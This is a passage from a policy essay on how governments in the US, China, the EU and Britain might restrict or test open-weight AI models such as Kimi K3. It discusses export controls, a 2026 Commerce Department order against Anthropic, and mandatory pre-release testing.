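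PGP also ran on an ordinary home computer, while K3 needs a server that costs $64 an hour to rent. Regulators could therefore also require companies that rent out such servers to check their customers' identities, but many of these companies are outside the United States. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported the day after the weights came out that engineers had already got K3 running on Chinese-made chips from Alibaba and Huawei. So Washington couldn't stop people from running K3 even if it controlled every Nvidia chip.

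Legal protection may be weaker for weights than for encryption code. The judges who sided with Bernstein stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and declined to say whether the same protection covered object code, the version that computers run. Weights look more like object code, since nobody can learn the author's ideas by reading 2.8 trillion numbers. A court might still protect them as part of scientific publication.

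The encryption precedent is also little help in judging whether a failure to restrict open weights would be tolerable. Strong encryption helped some criminals hide their messages, but it also made online banking and shopping possible, and few people now regret that it spread. Bedor's history gives no reason to expect the same of a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus.

### The June 2026 action against Anthropic

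In June the US government showed how quickly it could shut down a closed American model. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, received at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

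The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored access worldwide by 1 July.

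The department had used its power to tell a single company by confidential letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. The department treated use of the models the same way.

Harvard Law Review doubts that the order was lawful. Customers get answers from Fable without seeing its weights or code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But people can also work out a program's source code from its object code, with difficulty, and the rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the order, calling the legal authority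 plausible and the facts unclear. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department seems to have withdrawn the order before any court ruled on it.

Handing someone the weights of a controlled model probably counts as releasing the technology, so the government has a stronger case for controlling unpublished weights than for controlling access to a service. Once the developer publishes the weights, however, they probably fall under an exception for software that is already widely available, and there is no service to turn off.

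An American company's weights are therefore easiest to control just before it publishes them. The government could in principle have sent Amazon a letter before Amazon released Ergo, though Amazon could have responded with Bernstein's argument. The government could also rewrite the exception, as it did in the 1990s to keep published encryption code under control. The Biden administration chose not to do this for AI. Its January 2025 rule covered the weights of some advanced closed models but not published weights, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

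### Slowing the next release

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The most promising is the computing power that laboratories need for training. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) provides the best evidence so far that controlling it could work. People familiar with Moonshot's plans said the company usually leaves six months between major releases, but expected the gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. Zhipu has delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, and said the new American rule on overseas computing could push the release into 2027.

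A longer interval would also make the best open model older on average. If a laboratory's models are *L* months behind the frontier when they come out, and *I* months pass between releases, then

average lag = L + I ÷ 2.

With the three-month lag that Raschka measured for K3, this gives six months at the current pace and nine if Moonshot released only once a year. Defenders would then have 50% more time to prepare.

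The real effect would probably be smaller, because other laboratories would release models in between. Moonshot's forecast also assumes a complete cut-off, which the American rule may not produce. Laboratories also adapt. On 23 November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model and, according to Zhipu, performs as well as models three or four times that size. The sources were anonymous, and Chinese companies have some interest in making the rules sound harsh.

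Controls on computing also don't distinguish open models from closed ones. They would slow K4 whether or not Moonshot published its weights, and they don't apply to Ergo.

Lambert warns that heavy regulation would only delay the inevitable while leading people to think they no longer needed to act. That could happen, but a government that gains three months could also use them to fix old hospital computers.

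China's government can forbid releases as well as slow them. In July, Fortune (2026) described meetings between China's Ministry of Commerce and companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models, open or closed. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought Beijing would not be comfortable for long with companies publishing ever more powerful models whose safeguards anyone could remove.

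Xi promised openness that month, but on 16 October the ministry proposed new export controls. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 more technologies and restrict 26 others, and that the government called the draft routine and not directed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) counts 23 AI technologies in the draft, including some used in models and agents. The rules would cover models that contain restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, but not when they are accessed through a service that stays in China.

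If the rules take effect, publishing weights may therefore require approval, while selling access would not. An account affiliated with state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). This suggests that Beijing wants to supervise open releases rather than end them. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

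### Testing before release

Mandatory testing would let governments judge each model by what it can do, regardless of who made it. Developers would submit any sufficiently capable model before release, and testers would check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or escape human control. For an open-weight model, testers would also need to test a version with the refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

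Such tests could give different results for models that a ban on Chinese AI would treat alike. If the limit for hacking were the ability to build complete exploits, K3 would have passed on its July results, since it built none in 41 tasks, while GLM-5.3 would have failed.

Amodei asked for such tests in his July statement for Anthropic, with an exemption for less capable models from startups and universities. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei also supports a testing body like FINRA, the industry organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under a government regulator. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body. The Great American AI Act, a bill, would instead have CAISI oversee a network of approved auditors. Tech Policy Press published a similar argument that banning open models is a terrible idea, but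 that this doesn't justify exempting them from rules on risk.

The main difficulty is restricting foreign developers. Just Security proposes requiring models to pass the tests before anyone may offer them on the American market. China already reviews models before companies may offer them to the public, though mainly for political content, so Chinese developers could hardly call this requirement unusual. A company like Moonshot might change a model to keep its American customers.

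But if Moonshot published a model that had failed, or that it had never submitted, the penalty would fall on American businesses that wanted to use it. Amodei's own objection to a ban, that it wouldn't bind attackers, applies here too. He acknowledges this and says testing would have to be global, with the Chinese Communist Party's agreement. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons because it would be in as much danger as anyone. Just Security suggests a neutral international agency whose results every government would accept, but no such agency exists.

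Rules that only American developers obeyed could make matters worse. Another article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. Testing is much milder than a shutdown, but slow or expensive tests could have some of the same effect.

The open letter organised by Microsoft and Nvidia asks the government to pay for testing tools but not to require tests. It says protections should be "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That position is close to Amodei's if a harmful result in a laboratory test counts as a demonstration. If the harm has to happen first, the protections would come too late for any copies people had already downloaded. Just Security quotes a letter from 179 AI companies, apparently the Little Tech Association's, that asked for continued access to open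 models "with proportionate safeguards", which could easily include a test.

### What governments had done by December

In the United States, the push for restrictions weakened within weeks. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that senior officials had debated sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. After protests from Silicon Valley, the officials turned to making American models more competitive. Uren wrote in July that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. By mid-October, according to Zhou, it had listed none of the open-model developers over distillation. The November rule on overseas computing was the strongest measure it took against them.

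The federal government's main programme for testing new models doesn't cover K3. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that the framework applied to closed models and expressly did not restrict open ones after release. One lobbyist said the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

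The arrangement is also less voluntary for American companies than it sounds. An October analysis in Lawfare called it a licensing system in practice, partly because of what happened to Anthropic in June. An American developer of closed models could therefore face more government control than a Chinese developer of open ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that this could help Chinese companies.

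Congress has gone furthest in restricting what the government itself buys. Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using covered Chinese AI, with waivers for purposes such as research, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would extend a ban to the whole federal government and to software that relies on Chinese models. This would also affect software used well outside government, because a company that sells the same program to banks and the Treasury would have to remove K3 from it or maintain two versions.

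Neither that bill nor the Senate's section on derivative models seems to have become law by early December. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' defence bills in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, the full House had passed its version but only a committee had approved the Senate's.

The European Union has the most developed law on the subject, and it applies to developers anywhere who offer their models in Europe. Its AI Act excuses open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common rule of thumb puts the training calculations at six times the active parameters times the number of training tokens. For K3, with 104 billion active parameters, the threshold would be

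10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

Moonshot hasn't disclosed K3's token count, but it trained the smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 is probably near or over the line. Developers above the line must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine those who don't, or order them to withdraw a model from the European market. Such an order could end Moonshot's own sales in Europe, but people who had already downloaded K3 would still have their copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models that covers Europe's rules, concludes that current governance frameworks are unequipped for the risks.

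Britain has no comparable law. UK AISI can test any model once its weights are public, but before that it depends on what the developer makes available, as it did with K3 in July.
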